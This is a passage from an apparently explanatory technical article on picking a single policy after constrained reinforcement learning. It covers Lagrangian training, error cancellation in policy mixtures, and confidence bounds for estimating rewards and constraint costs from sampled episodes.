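# Choosing a single policy from constrained reinforcement learning when rewards and constraint costs are estimated from sampled episodes

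## Why does constrained training leave a choice among policies?

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping one or more costs below set limits. Ordinary reinforcement learning has only the reward. Engineers add constraints when a single score would hide something they care about. A delivery robot, for example, should be quick but also seldom hit anything.

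The program learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode is one complete run of a policy, and it yields a total reward and a total for each cost. These totals can differ between episodes of the same policy because the environment, and often the policy itself, is partly random. Constrained training therefore uses expected reward and expected cost, the averages a policy would reach over infinitely many episodes.

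In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation*, for example, Sengupta, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies in a simulated warehouse where people and robots move items between storage containers to free up space. Each policy assigns containers to stations, and its reward is the number of containers emptied per hour. Four constraints cover the number of large containers on the floor, the balance between containers being emptied and containers being filled, and the workload at the human and the robot stations. A policy that maximizes only the reward will overload the human stations.

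### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

Write R(π) for the expected reward of a policy π, Cᵢ(π) for its expected total of cost i, and bᵢ for the limit on that cost, meaning the largest expected cost per episode that the constraint allows. With m constraints the problem is:

maximise R(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m.

A policy is feasible if it meets all m conditions and infeasible otherwise. The conditions apply to expected values, so a feasible policy may still exceed a limit in a particular episode.

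Standard learning algorithms maximise one number and have no notion of a limit. The usual way round this is the Lagrangian, a device from optimisation theory that folds the constraints into the score:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − Σᵢ λᵢ (Cᵢ(π) − bᵢ).

Each multiplier λᵢ is zero or more and sets the penalty per unit of cost above limit i. A policy that stays under the limit makes the bracket negative, so it receives a bonus of λᵢ for each unit of allowance it leaves unused. This bonus causes much of the trouble discussed later, although it looks harmless here.

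Once the Lagrange multipliers are fixed, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with an adjusted reward. The right multipliers aren't known in advance, so training has to find them as it goes. If a multiplier is too low, the learned policy exceeds the limit, and if it is too high, the policy earns less reward than the limit allows.

### One round of training

A common scheme treats the search as a repeated game between a learner, which picks policies to raise the Lagrangian, and a regulator, which picks multipliers to lower it. In the version that Sengupta and colleagues use, round t runs as follows.

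The learner takes the current multipliers λₜ and trains a policy πₜ that comes as close as it can to maximising L(π, λₜ). In the warehouse this step is a run of deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm that trains a neural network to predict the long-run value of each action. Next the system runs πₜ for a number of episodes and averages the costs. The regulator then adjusts each price:

new λᵢ = max{0, λᵢ + η (measured cost i − bᵢ)},

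where η is a step size. The price rises after a violation and falls otherwise, though never below zero, and a cap on the sum of the multipliers stops them from running away. Then the next round begins. The policy held at one round is an iterate, and after T rounds there are T of them on disk.

The cost measurements can be quite rough. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, suggest averaging the last n episodes of the learner's training run instead of running a separate evaluation. They note that those episodes may misrepresent the final policy if it was still changing.

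### What the guarantee covers

The theoretical guarantee for this loop applies to the average of all the rounds. To run that average as a policy, researchers use a mixture, which draws one of the T iterates at random before each episode and follows it until the episode ends. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) point out in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* that a mixture's expected reward and costs are the plain averages of its members' expected rewards and costs. Here, D̄ is the uniform mixture of all T iterates, and λ̄ is the average of the multipliers over training.

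The argument goes back to work on repeated games by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire in the 1990s.

1. Each iterate is the best reply to its own multipliers. So the Lagrangian that the learner collected, averaged over rounds, is at least what any fixed alternative D would have collected against the same multipliers. L is linear in λ, so that second quantity equals L(D, λ̄).
2. The regulator's update rule has low regret: over many rounds it does almost as well as the best fixed multiplier chosen with hindsight. So the same average is at most L(D̄, λ) plus a small error, whichever λ one compares with.
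3. Together these give L(D, λ̄) ≤ L(D̄, λ) + ν for every D and every allowed λ.

The error ν is the sum of the regulator's average regret and the learner's shortfall from a best response. With the update above, the average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

Two substitutions into this inequality give guarantees for the original problem. Setting λ to zero and D to the best feasible mixture shows that D̄'s reward is at most ν below that mixture's. Setting D to D̄, the multiplier on the worst-violated constraint to the cap Λ, and the other multipliers to zero shows that D̄ exceeds that constraint's limit by at most ν / (Λ − Σᵢ λ̄ᵢ). *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints with Applications to Fairness, Recall, Churn, and Other Goals* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) proves the result in this form and shows that the denominator stays positive for a large enough cap, provided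 some solution is strictly within every constraint's limit.

The derivation gets from T rounds to one object only by averaging, so it does not bound any individual πₜ. An average can satisfy a limit that half of its members violate. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this about their own guarantee. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that, in practice, one cannot stop such a procedure at some round k and claim that the policy in hand is close to optimal.

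### Why not deploy the mixture?

Even when the guarantee applies to the mixture, people mostly don't deploy the mixture. The first reason is storage, since a mixture of T neural networks requires keeping all T of them. Averaging their parameters into one network does not average their behaviour, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call finding a compact description of the averaged policy a difficult problem in itself.

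Cotter and colleagues measure the objective and constraints for every iterate, then solve a linear program for the best weights on the iterates. With m constraints, some optimal solution puts weight on at most m + 1 iterates, so a problem with one constraint needs at most two policies. This largely solves the storage problem, but the policy is still drawn at random.

The more serious objection to a mixture is the random draw. A mixture satisfies the constraints on average over many episodes, but a person affected by it may experience only one. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, call this undesirable in safety-critical applications, because any single policy drawn from the mixture may break the constraints badly. Le and colleagues tested their method on a simulated racing car that had to keep to its lane and drive smoothly. A mixture could meet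 a lane-keeping limit there by combining a policy that stays close to the centre line with one that wanders, but only one of them would control the car on any given lap.

A warehouse that runs thousands of similar shifts may care only about the long-run average, in which case a mixture of two or three policies is a good answer. Choosing a single policy matters more to teams that have to certify the policy, explain it, or answer for a single bad episode.

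### Error cancellation

A mixture of policies can meet its limits on average because some of its policies exceed them while others stay below. This is called error cancellation. Sengupta and colleagues give the example of a world with a safe region in the middle and a danger region on either side. An ideal policy stays in the middle. A mixture could instead alternate between a policy that goes left and one that goes right, which would break the constraints every time but look feasible in expectation.

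The original example has no numbers, and it works only for some ways of measuring cost. If the cost were time spent in danger, both policies would add to it, and mixing them would not cancel it out. Suppose instead that the system measures average position, with −1 for the left region, 0 for the middle and +1 for the right, and that two constraints require the position to be at most 0.1 to the right and at most 0.1 to the left. The left-going and right-going policies each violate one constraint by 0.9, while an even mixture has average position 0 and satisfies both. Neither policy is feasible on its own, so no method of selecting between them could find a good one.

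Evidence suggests that this behaviour is not rare in real training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues analyse a small monitoring task with three places, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two outer posts and otherwise as much time as possible at a central one. Under the Lagrangian, a step at the centre is worth 1 and a step at each outer post is worth that post's multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy spends half its time at the centre, which leaves too little for the other two. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the best policy stays at that post. If both equal 1, every policy ties. So no choice of multipliers makes a feasible policy the only optimum. Yet when they ran the loop, switching policies as the multipliers moved, the average time at each outer post came out at the required third.

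A constrained problem often needs a policy that randomises. In every round, however, the learner solves an unconstrained problem, which always has an optimal policy that picks one action in each situation. The learner therefore tends to return policies at the extremes, and training swings between them.

Simulations in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) show the same thing for the unmodified versions of two standard algorithms of this family. Their total violation can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds when rounds that satisfy the constraints aren't allowed to offset rounds that violate them. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes the problem to oscillation, which keeps the individual iterates from becoming even approximately feasible. The warehouse multipliers for human workload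 and container balance also oscillated as the policies moved in and out of compliance.

A constraint can be scored without cancellation by adding up the violations and counting every round within the limit as zero. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) lists cancellation among the limitations of its own violation measure and gives this stricter alternative. In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea during training by removing the credit for unused allowance, which leads to what later sections call the positive-part Lagrangian.

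### A running example with two policies

The smallest example of the difficulty has one constraint and two policies. Episode cost lies between 0 and 1, and the limit is 0.5. Policy A has expected reward 1 and expected cost 1, while policy B has expected reward 0 and expected cost 0.

| | Expected reward | Expected cost | Feasible? | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 1 | No | 1 − 0.5λ |
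| Policy B | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0.5λ |
| Even mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 |

A mixture that draws A with probability p has reward p and cost p. The limit therefore restricts p to at most 0.5, so the even mixture achieves the highest possible reward within the limit, 0.5. The two Lagrangians are equal at the optimal multiplier, λ* = 1. The learner selects A when λ is below 1, B when λ is above 1, and can select either when λ is exactly 1.

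With a starting multiplier of 0 and a step size of 0.6, each round of A raises the multiplier by 0.3, because A exceeds the limit by 0.5, and each round of B lowers it by 0.3. The learner chooses A at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, then switches to B at 1.2. That brings the multiplier back to 0.9, so the learner returns to A, and the two alternate for the rest of training. After 100 rounds, the saved iterates are 52 copies of A and 48 of B, and their mixture has an expected cost of 0.52. After 1,000 rounds, the expected cost is 0.502. The average multiplier λ̄ is about 1.03 after 100 rounds and drifts towards 1.05. A smaller step size would bring it closer to 1.

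The average violation approaches zero because the multiplier stays bounded. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the multiplier as a memory of the accumulated shortfall, and here it equals 0.6 times the sum of all violations so far, with rounds of B counting as negative. Since the multiplier never exceeds 1.2, the sum never exceeds 2, and the average violation over T rounds is at most 2/T. The stricter count gives B no credit, so every round of A adds another 0.5, and the total reaches 26 after 100 rounds and 251 after 1,000.

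Researchers use nearly the same example to test algorithms. Lu and colleagues compare methods on a problem with two actions, one that earns the reward and one that satisfies the constraint, where the best policy takes the first action 30% of the time. If the constraint is restated as a limit on cost, these actions are A and B, and the limit is 0.3. A standard algorithm's policies oscillated on this problem over 1,000 rounds.

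The example is deliberately narrow in one respect: a single policy that flips a coin between the two actions would be optimal, with no need for a mixture. Training never saves that policy because, at almost every penalty weight, one of the two policies that always take the same action scores higher.

### The selection problem

Training thus ends with T saved iterates, π₁ to π_T, and a guarantee that does not apply to any particular one. Some newer algorithms, including the one Lu and colleagues propose, steer the final policy itself towards the optimum, but the common loop described above requires someone to choose one of the iterates.

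Because the mixture's reward and costs are averages over the iterates, some iterate must have at least the mixture's reward, and for each constraint some iterate must have a cost no higher than the mixture's, but these may be different iterates. In the running example, A has a higher reward than the mixture and B has a lower cost, but the only feasible single policy has zero reward, so choosing it over the mixture gives up the mixture's entire reward of 0.5. Finding a suitable single policy can be harder with several constraints, since it has to satisfy all of them at once.

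The person choosing a policy also doesn't know the true values R(πₜ) and Cᵢ(πₜ). The usual substitute is to run each iterate for n fresh episodes and average the results, as Sengupta and colleagues assume when analyzing their selection rule. This takes nT episodes and produces T estimated rewards and mT estimated costs, each with an unknown error. From these estimates, the person must pick one policy to deploy, ideally the feasible iterate with the highest expected reward.

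## How far can an estimate from n episodes be from the truth?

In the running example, one episode of each policy is enough to find its expected cost, because neither policy's cost varies. Most policies' costs do vary, so an average over n episodes differs from the expected cost by an unknown amount, which statistical methods can bound. The simplest case is a single policy that the evaluator fixed before running the episodes.

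### The sample mean and its standard error

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the total costs of n episodes of a policy π. The usual estimate of C(π) is the sample mean, Ĉ = (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n. It is unbiased, which means that the average of the estimates over many repeated evaluations would approach C(π), but any one estimate can still be well above or below C(π).

The sample standard deviation s describes how much costs differ between episodes:

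s² = Σⱼ (Xⱼ − Ĉ)² / (n − 1).

Dividing the sample standard deviation s by √n gives the standard error, an estimate of how much Ĉ would vary between evaluations. With 100 episodes and s = 0.3, the standard error is 0.03. Halving it takes four times as many episodes.

A plug-in estimate puts sample averages into a formula in place of the true expected values. The plug-in Lagrangian at a fixed multiplier λ is unbiased because the formula only adds and subtracts fixed multiples of averages. But any error in the estimated cost is multiplied by λ, so if λ is 5, a cost error of 0.03 changes the Lagrangian by 0.15.

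### Upper confidence bounds

When a policy has a cost limit, the dangerous mistake is underestimating its cost, so evaluators mostly want a one-sided guarantee. A 95% upper confidence bound is a number U, computed from the episodes, that is at least C(π) in 95% or more of all possible evaluations. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) point out that the probability is over random samples, since the true cost is a fixed number. Below, δ is the allowed chance of failure, here 0.05.

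Most bounds take the form U = Ĉ + margin, so checking that U is within the limit is the same as checking that Ĉ is at most the limit minus the margin.

One case shows how much the methods differ: 100 episodes, costs between 0 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.3, and 95% confidence.

**Hoeffding's bound.** Wassily Hoeffding published the standard result for quantities with a known range in 1963. For costs between 0 and 1 it is:

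U = Ĉ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For a wider range, multiply the margin by the width of the range. The bound needs independent episodes and a known range, and nothing else. The proof, which the lecture notes give in full, goes roughly as follows for an underestimate of size ε:

1. Pick a number u > 0 and look at e raised to u times the total underestimate. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, turns the average of this exponential into a bound on the chance of a large error.
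2. Because the episodes are independent, that average is a product of n averages, one per episode.
3. Each factor is at most e^(u²/8) for any cost between 0 and 1.
4. Setting u = 4ε makes the result as small as possible, and the chance of underestimating by ε or more comes out at no more than e^(−2nε²).

In the example the margin is √(ln 20 / 200), or about 0.122. The formula doesn't contain s, so a policy whose cost hardly varies gets the same margin as one whose cost varies widely. The margin is therefore wider than necessary for steady policies, but an evaluator can calculate it before running any episodes. A margin of 0.05 would take 600 episodes.

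**Empirical Bernstein.** Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, bring in the observed spread:

U = Ĉ + s√(2 ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The newer bound makes the same assumptions as Hoeffding's. Its last term accounts for estimating the spread from the same episodes. With s = 0.3 and n = 100, the two terms are 0.081 and 0.087, so the margin is 0.168, which is wider than Hoeffding's. At that s, the newer bound becomes tighter only after about 445 episodes. A less variable policy, with s = 0.05, already gets a margin of 0.10 from 100 episodes.

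**Student's t.** The textbook bound is:

U = Ĉ + t · s/√n,

where t is the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, or 1.66 for 100 episodes. The margin is 0.050, less than half of Hoeffding's.

The saving comes from assuming that the sample mean follows a normal distribution. This is exact only if the costs themselves are normal; otherwise, the approximation improves as n grows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) uses Student's bound to check language models against a harm limit, acknowledges the approximation, and gives a version with Hoeffding's bound as an alternative. The common rule of thumb that 30 samples are enough can fail. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) shows a long-tailed distribution for which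 the distribution of the sample mean is still visibly skewed at 80 samples.

Phan and colleagues build on Anderson's bound, a 1969 method based on the whole sample. It draws a band around the observed distribution of costs, wide enough to contain the true distribution with the required confidence, and uses the worst distribution inside the band. At n = 100, this amounts to replacing the lowest 12.2% of episode costs with 1. If half the episodes cost 0.2 and half cost 0.8, the margin is 0.098. Anderson's bound is never worse than Hoeffding's at commonly used confidence levels, and Phan and colleagues' own bound is never worse than Anderson's.

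### Yes-or-no costs

Many constraints depend on whether an event occurs during an episode, such as a robot hitting something. The cost is then 0 or 1, and its expected value is the violation rate p. The number of violations in n episodes follows a binomial distribution, so the error in the estimate of p can be bounded without approximation.

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson worked out the exact bound in 1934. If k episodes had a violation, the upper bound is the rate p at which k or fewer violations would have probability exactly δ:

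P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k) = δ.

If 10% of episodes violate the constraint, an indicator that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the example. With 10 violations in 100 episodes, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.164, which is 0.064 above the estimate.

The bound is slightly conservative because the number of violations is always a whole number. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) lists refinements of the two-sided version that are shorter and still guarantee coverage, although one of them can return a set with a gap in it. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the plain Clopper–Pearson interval for simulated systems. Estimating a probability to within 0.01 either way at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs with Hoeffding's bound and at most 9,701 with Clopper–Pearson.

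### Betting-based bounds

The newest family of bounds turns the question into a gambling game. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, imagine a gambler for every candidate value m of the expected cost. To find an upper bound, each gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, before every episode, that the cost will fall below m. After n episodes the gambler holds:

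K(m) = (1 + θ₁(m − X₁)) × … × (1 + θₙ(m − Xₙ)).

The stake θⱼ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − m) and may depend only on earlier episodes. If the expected cost really is m, every bet is fair, and the gambler's expected money stays at 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance of finishing with 20 units or more is then at most 5%. If the gambler finishes with 20 or more, we reject m as implausible. The upper bound is the largest m not rejected.

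This method again assumes only a known range and something close to independence. How tight the bound is depends on how the stakes are chosen. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas estimate the variance as they go and bet more when costs vary little. As *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes, Hoeffding's and Bernstein's bounds correspond to particular betting strategies, though not especially good ones.

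No simple formula gives the margin for a particular sample. In large samples, a good betting strategy brings it close to σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), where σ is the true standard deviation. Voráček and Orabona (2025) prove this in *STaR-Bets* for a method that sizes its bets according to the spread. In the example, this expression is about 0.073.

They then improve the method by letting the gambler consider how many episodes remain and how much money is still needed, and stop on reaching the target. In their simulations with 1,000 repetitions, the improved bounds were close to Student's in width. On one set of skewed data, Student's interval was shorter but contained the true mean much less often than its stated confidence level. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) similarly found that Hoeffding's bound was safe but loose, and that Student's interval was tighter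 but unreliable.

For graded costs with a known range, the betting method now looks like the best default. Clopper–Pearson is simpler when costs are yes-or-no, and Hoeffding's formula is still useful for planning.

### Covering every candidate at once

With T policies and m constraints, an evaluator computes mT bounds. If each bound fails 5% of the time, about five could fail with 100 policies and one constraint. Someone choosing among the policies needs all the bounds to hold at the same time.

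The union bound guarantees that the chance of at least one of several events happening is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So if each of the mT bounds has a δ/(mT) chance of failing, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. The evaluator therefore replaces δ with δ/(mT) in whichever formula they use. Maurer and Pontil state the resulting versions of both Hoeffding's bound and their own.

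For 100 policies and one constraint, δ falls from 0.05 to 0.0005:

| Bound | Margin, one policy | Margin, 100 policies | Assumption beyond independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 0.050 | 0.102 | Normal sample mean |
| Clopper–Pearson, 10 violations | 0.064 | 0.134 | Yes-or-no costs |
| Betting, large-sample value | 0.073 | 0.117 | Known range |
| Anderson, costs of 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.098 | 0.156 | Known range |
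| Hoeffding | 0.122 | 0.195 | Known range |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.168 | 0.318 | Known range |

Hoeffding's margin depends on the logarithm of the number of policies, so a longer list widens it only slightly. Going from 100 policies to 1,000 raises the margin from 0.195 to 0.223. With 100 policies, going from one constraint to four, as in the warehouse, raises it from 0.195 to 0.212. To get back to the original 0.122 with 100 policies and one constraint, the evaluator needs 254 episodes per policy, or 25,400 in all.

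Student's bound becomes less reliable as δ shrinks. At 99.95% confidence, it depends on the far tail of the normal distribution, where the approximation is least accurate. On yes-or-no costs with 10 violations, its margin is 0.102, well below the exact margin of 0.134. The betting figure in that column also comes from a large-sample formula, so it is probably optimistic too.

The union bound doesn't require the failures to be independent, so an evaluator can measure all m costs in the same episodes and run every policy on the same random seeds. Kim, Andradóttir and colleagues (2026) allow both in *Feasibility Determination for Subjective Probability Constraints*, in their procedure for checking simulated systems against probability limits. Because the guarantee covers every policy on the list, it also covers whichever one someone later picks. Evaluators who also want to bound the rewards,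 and errors in both directions, have 2(m + 1)T events to cover. With one constraint and 100 policies, that is 400 events, and Hoeffding's margin is 0.212 for rewards and costs on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Estimated violations are too high on average

The sample mean is unbiased, but the violation computed from it usually isn't when a cost within the limit counts as zero:

true violation = max{0, C(π) − b}, plug-in violation = max{0, Ĉ − b}.

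If a policy's true cost is exactly at the limit, its true violation is zero, but its estimated violation is biased upward. About half of all evaluations underestimate the cost and give a violation of zero. The other half overestimate it by 0.8 standard errors on average, and the whole excess counts as a violation. The average estimated violation is therefore about 0.4 standard errors (exactly 1/√(2π), or 0.399, if the sample mean is normal). With a standard error of 0.03, the bias is 0.012.

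The bias is always upward, because cutting off the negative values can only raise the average. It shrinks quickly as the true cost moves away from the limit in either direction, to 0.08 standard errors at a distance of one standard error and below 0.01 at two. But constrained training tends to push policies towards their limits, so many candidates may be where the bias is largest.

Taking the worst of several violations increases the overestimate, since any one of the estimates can be too high. For a policy exactly at every limit, with independent errors of equal size, the estimated worst violation averages 0.68 standard errors with two constraints and 1.05 with four. These averages are lower when the costs rise and fall together and higher when they move in opposite directions.

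This matters for the positive-part Lagrangian, which penalizes the worst violation. Suppose there is one constraint, and two policies have the same reward and a true cost exactly at the limit. The standard deviation of the cost per episode is 0.3 for one policy and 0.1 for the other. After 100 episodes each, their estimated violations are 0.012 and 0.004 on average. The positive-part Lagrangian multiplies this difference by λ, so it favours the policy with the less variable cost, although the two are equally feasible. The ordinary Lagrangian does not have this bias at a fixed multiplier.

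An upward bias is not a safeguard, because nearly half of all evaluations of a policy slightly over its limit still show no violation.

### Rare disasters

If a policy causes a violation with probability p in each episode, the chance of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To certify with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which requires at least 299 episodes, all free of violations. If the evaluator decides in advance to allow one violation, the minimum rises to 473 episodes, and for two it is 628.

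The betting game gives the same answer. A gambler who always bets the maximum against the hypothesis m = 0.01 multiplies the money by 1/0.99 after each episode without a violation and loses all of it after a violation. Starting with 1 unit, the gambler passes 20 units at episode 299 if no violations occur.

Other methods need far more episodes, even when every one is clean. Empirical Bernstein needs 862, and Hoeffding's bound needs 14,979 because it doesn't adjust for the small spread. Certifying a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean episodes with the exact bound. With a union bound over 100 candidates, the 1% target takes 757 clean episodes per candidate.

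A policy also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.5% completes 299 episodes without a violation only 22% of the time, and even one with a rate of 0.1% fails about one time in four.

Student's bound can be far too low when violations are rare. If no violation occurs, the sample standard deviation is zero and so is the upper bound, no matter how many episodes the evaluator ran. For a policy with a 1% violation rate, 100 episodes contain no violation 37% of the time, so a bound that should hold in 95% of evaluations holds in only 63%.

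This interval did worse in a system simulated by Budde and colleagues, where a rare, very large reward dominates the mean. With 500 runs, the normal version of the interval contained the true mean about 39% of the time, against a nominal 95%. Constraint costs with a long upper tail cause the same problem. Most samples miss the tail, so the estimated mean and standard deviation are both too low, and a policy that violates the constraint can appear to satisfy it.

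### Costs without a known maximum

All the guaranteed bounds above require a maximum cost. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) cites a theorem of Bahadur and Savage that no useful finite-sample interval for a mean exists without some such restriction, because an outcome could be too rare to appear in the sample yet large enough to dominate the expected value. For costs with a known minimum but no maximum, Budde and colleagues give valid lower bounds on the expected cost, but these don't help show that it is small.

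Simulated episodes usually have a maximum length, so a limit on the cost per step also limits the total. If an episode has at most 1,000 steps and each step has a cost of at most 1, the total is at most 1,000. This range is so wide that Hoeffding's margin at n = 100 is 122, which makes the estimate almost useless for judging a policy whose typical total is 5.

Changing the constraint often works better. The evaluator can limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some threshold. Each episode then either exceeds the threshold or doesn't, so the exact bound applies again. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a company limits the chance that its yearly inventory cost exceeds $1.4 million. The new constraint doesn't account for how far above the threshold a bad episode goes, so it suits only some problems.

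### Why episodes must be independent and come after the policy

Steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way, because the formulas use only the episode's total. But dependence between episodes breaks the second step of Hoeffding's proof, and according to the lecture notes, the average of dependent samples may not even approach the expected value.

Simulated episodes can be dependent by accident. Suppose a warehouse evaluation runs 10 episodes on each of 10 floor layouts, and the layout almost completely determines the cost. The 100 episodes then contain about as much information as 10. The real standard error is 0.3/√10, or about 0.095, while the usual formula gives 0.3/√100, or 0.03. The betting bounds of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas need a slightly weaker assumption than independence, which is that each episode has the same expected cost whatever happened in the earlier ones.

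The number of episodes must not depend on the results either, unless the method allows for it. An evaluator who keeps adding episodes until the bound drops below the limit is more likely to pass a policy by chance. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found that most earlier work on their problem made this mistake, which invalidated the correctness proofs. They use confidence sequences, which hold at every sample size at once, so the evaluator can check the results at any time and stop. Betting produces these sequences naturally, because the chance that a gambler playing a fair game ever reaches 20 units is also at most 5%.

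Finally, the policy must be fixed before the episodes run, because the sample mean is unbiased only if their results did not affect the choice of policy. Training episodes don't meet this condition, since the learner changes the policy in response to them. This is a second problem with reusing the last n episodes of a training run, besides the one Miryoosefi and colleagues mention. In contrast, the policy πₜ is already fixed when the regulator begins measuring costs after each round, so those measurements are a fair sample for πₜ even though they influence later policies.

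Fresh evaluation episodes meet the condition for every candidate. Once someone uses them to choose a policy, they no longer meet it for that policy, and the resulting error is selection bias. The lecture notes add that calling the data a test set makes no difference if the results influenced the choice.

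## Does the highest estimated Lagrangian identify a near-best policy?

One way to choose a policy is to combine each policy's estimated reward and costs into a single score and pick the policy with the highest score. Sengupta and colleagues analyse such a rule in an appendix to their warehouse paper. Their theorem bounds how far the chosen policy's true score can fall below the best value any mixture could reach. The theorem is largely right, but its proof has gaps. The criticisms and repairs below are this reference's own derivations.

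### The score and the rule

The rule uses a score without the ordinary Lagrangian's bonus for unused allowance. For a policy or mixture D, let g(D) be the largest excess over any limit, and let [x]₊ mean x if x is positive and 0 otherwise:

g(D) = maxᵢ (Cᵢ(D) − bᵢ),

L₊(D, λ) = R(D) − λ [g(D)]₊.

This is the positive-part Lagrangian. It has a single multiplier λ, between 0 and a cap Λ, which penalizes only the worst violation. A policy within all its limits scores only its expected reward. In the running example, policy A still scores 1 − 0.5λ, but policy B's score drops from 0.5λ to 0.

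The idea comes from Eaton and colleagues, whose version charges for every violated constraint and adds up the charges. They also remark, without working it out, that someone who wants one policy could evaluate all the saved ones and keep the best performer. The rule that Sengupta and colleagues analyse does this in three steps:

1. Take the average multiplier λ̄ from training.
2. Run n episodes of each iterate Dₜ and average the rewards and costs.
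3. Compute the plug-in estimate L̂₊(Dₜ, λ̄) = R̂(Dₜ) − λ̄ [maxᵢ (Ĉᵢ(Dₜ) − bᵢ)]₊ for every iterate, and keep the one with the highest estimate, D\*.

The letter D allows for a learner that returns a mixture in some rounds, which will matter later.

### The published guarantee

Suppose an episode has H steps and each step's reward and costs lie between 0 and 1, so that every total lies between 0 and H. Lemma A.1, which the later workshop version numbers D.1, states that with probability at least 1 − δ all T estimates are within ε of the true scores, provided that

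n ≥ (1 + 2λ̄)² H² ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²).

Theorem A.1 then states that, with the same probability,

L₊(D\*, λ̄) ≥ L\* − (ν + 2ε + J).

L\* is the value of the game between learner and regulator, which is the highest score a mixture can reach when the regulator chooses λ to minimize that score. Raising λ never raises a score here, so the regulator can always choose the cap. If the cap is high enough, L\* is the reward of the best feasible mixture. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves, for one constraint, that no mixture has a higher ordinary Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier λ\* than the best feasible mixture. A mixture that breaks the limit is penalized more when λ is above λ\*, so it must then score strictly less than the best feasible one. With several constraints, the same argument works once λ exceeds the sum of the optimal multipliers. In the running example, L\* is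 0.5, the reward of the even mixture.

The theorem therefore compares a single iterate with the best mixture, which is a demanding standard. The three terms in the shortfall have different causes. Training contributes ν, because the average mixture D̄ may score up to ν less at λ̄ than the best mixture does. Estimation contributes 2ε. The last term, J, is the price of replacing the mixture with one of its members:

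J = L₊(D̄, λ̄) − (1/T) Σₜ L₊(Dₜ, λ̄).

Sengupta and colleagues call J the Jensen gap. J is never negative because L₊ is concave in the mixture and, by Jensen's inequality, a concave function of an average is at least the average of the function's values.

### Proof of the theorem

The 2ε takes one line. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, then for any iterate Dₜ

L₊(Dₜ) ≤ L̂₊(Dₜ) + ε ≤ L̂₊(D\*) + ε ≤ L₊(D\*) + 2ε.

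The first and last steps use the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle one uses the fact that D\* has the highest estimate. The 2ε bound can't be improved in general. For example, if ε = 0.1 and two policies have true scores of 0.80 and 0.61, their estimates could be 0.70 and 0.71. Choosing the higher estimate then gives the second policy, whose true score is lower by 0.19, almost the full 2ε.

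The rest is bookkeeping. The best iterate scores at least as much as the average iterate, which scores J less than D̄, and D̄ scores at least L\* − ν. Adding the three losses gives the theorem. (One printed line averages the Dₜ themselves where it should average their scores, a harmless slip.)

The one-line argument works for any list of candidates and any score, however training went. So if the estimates are accurate, the rule always picks a policy whose true score is close to the highest *among the candidates*. The weak points are the lemma used to show that the estimates are accurate and the term J.

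### The gap in the lemma's proof

The published proof defines a single episode's score Z as the reward minus λ̄ times the positive part of the worst excess. It treats L̂₊ as the average of n independent copies of Z and applies Hoeffding's bound to that average.

But L̂₊ is not an average of per-episode scores. The estimator averages each cost over the episodes first, and only then takes the maximum and the positive part. (As printed, Z even contains the policy's expected reward and costs, which no single episode reveals. The argument makes sense only if they stand for that episode's totals.)

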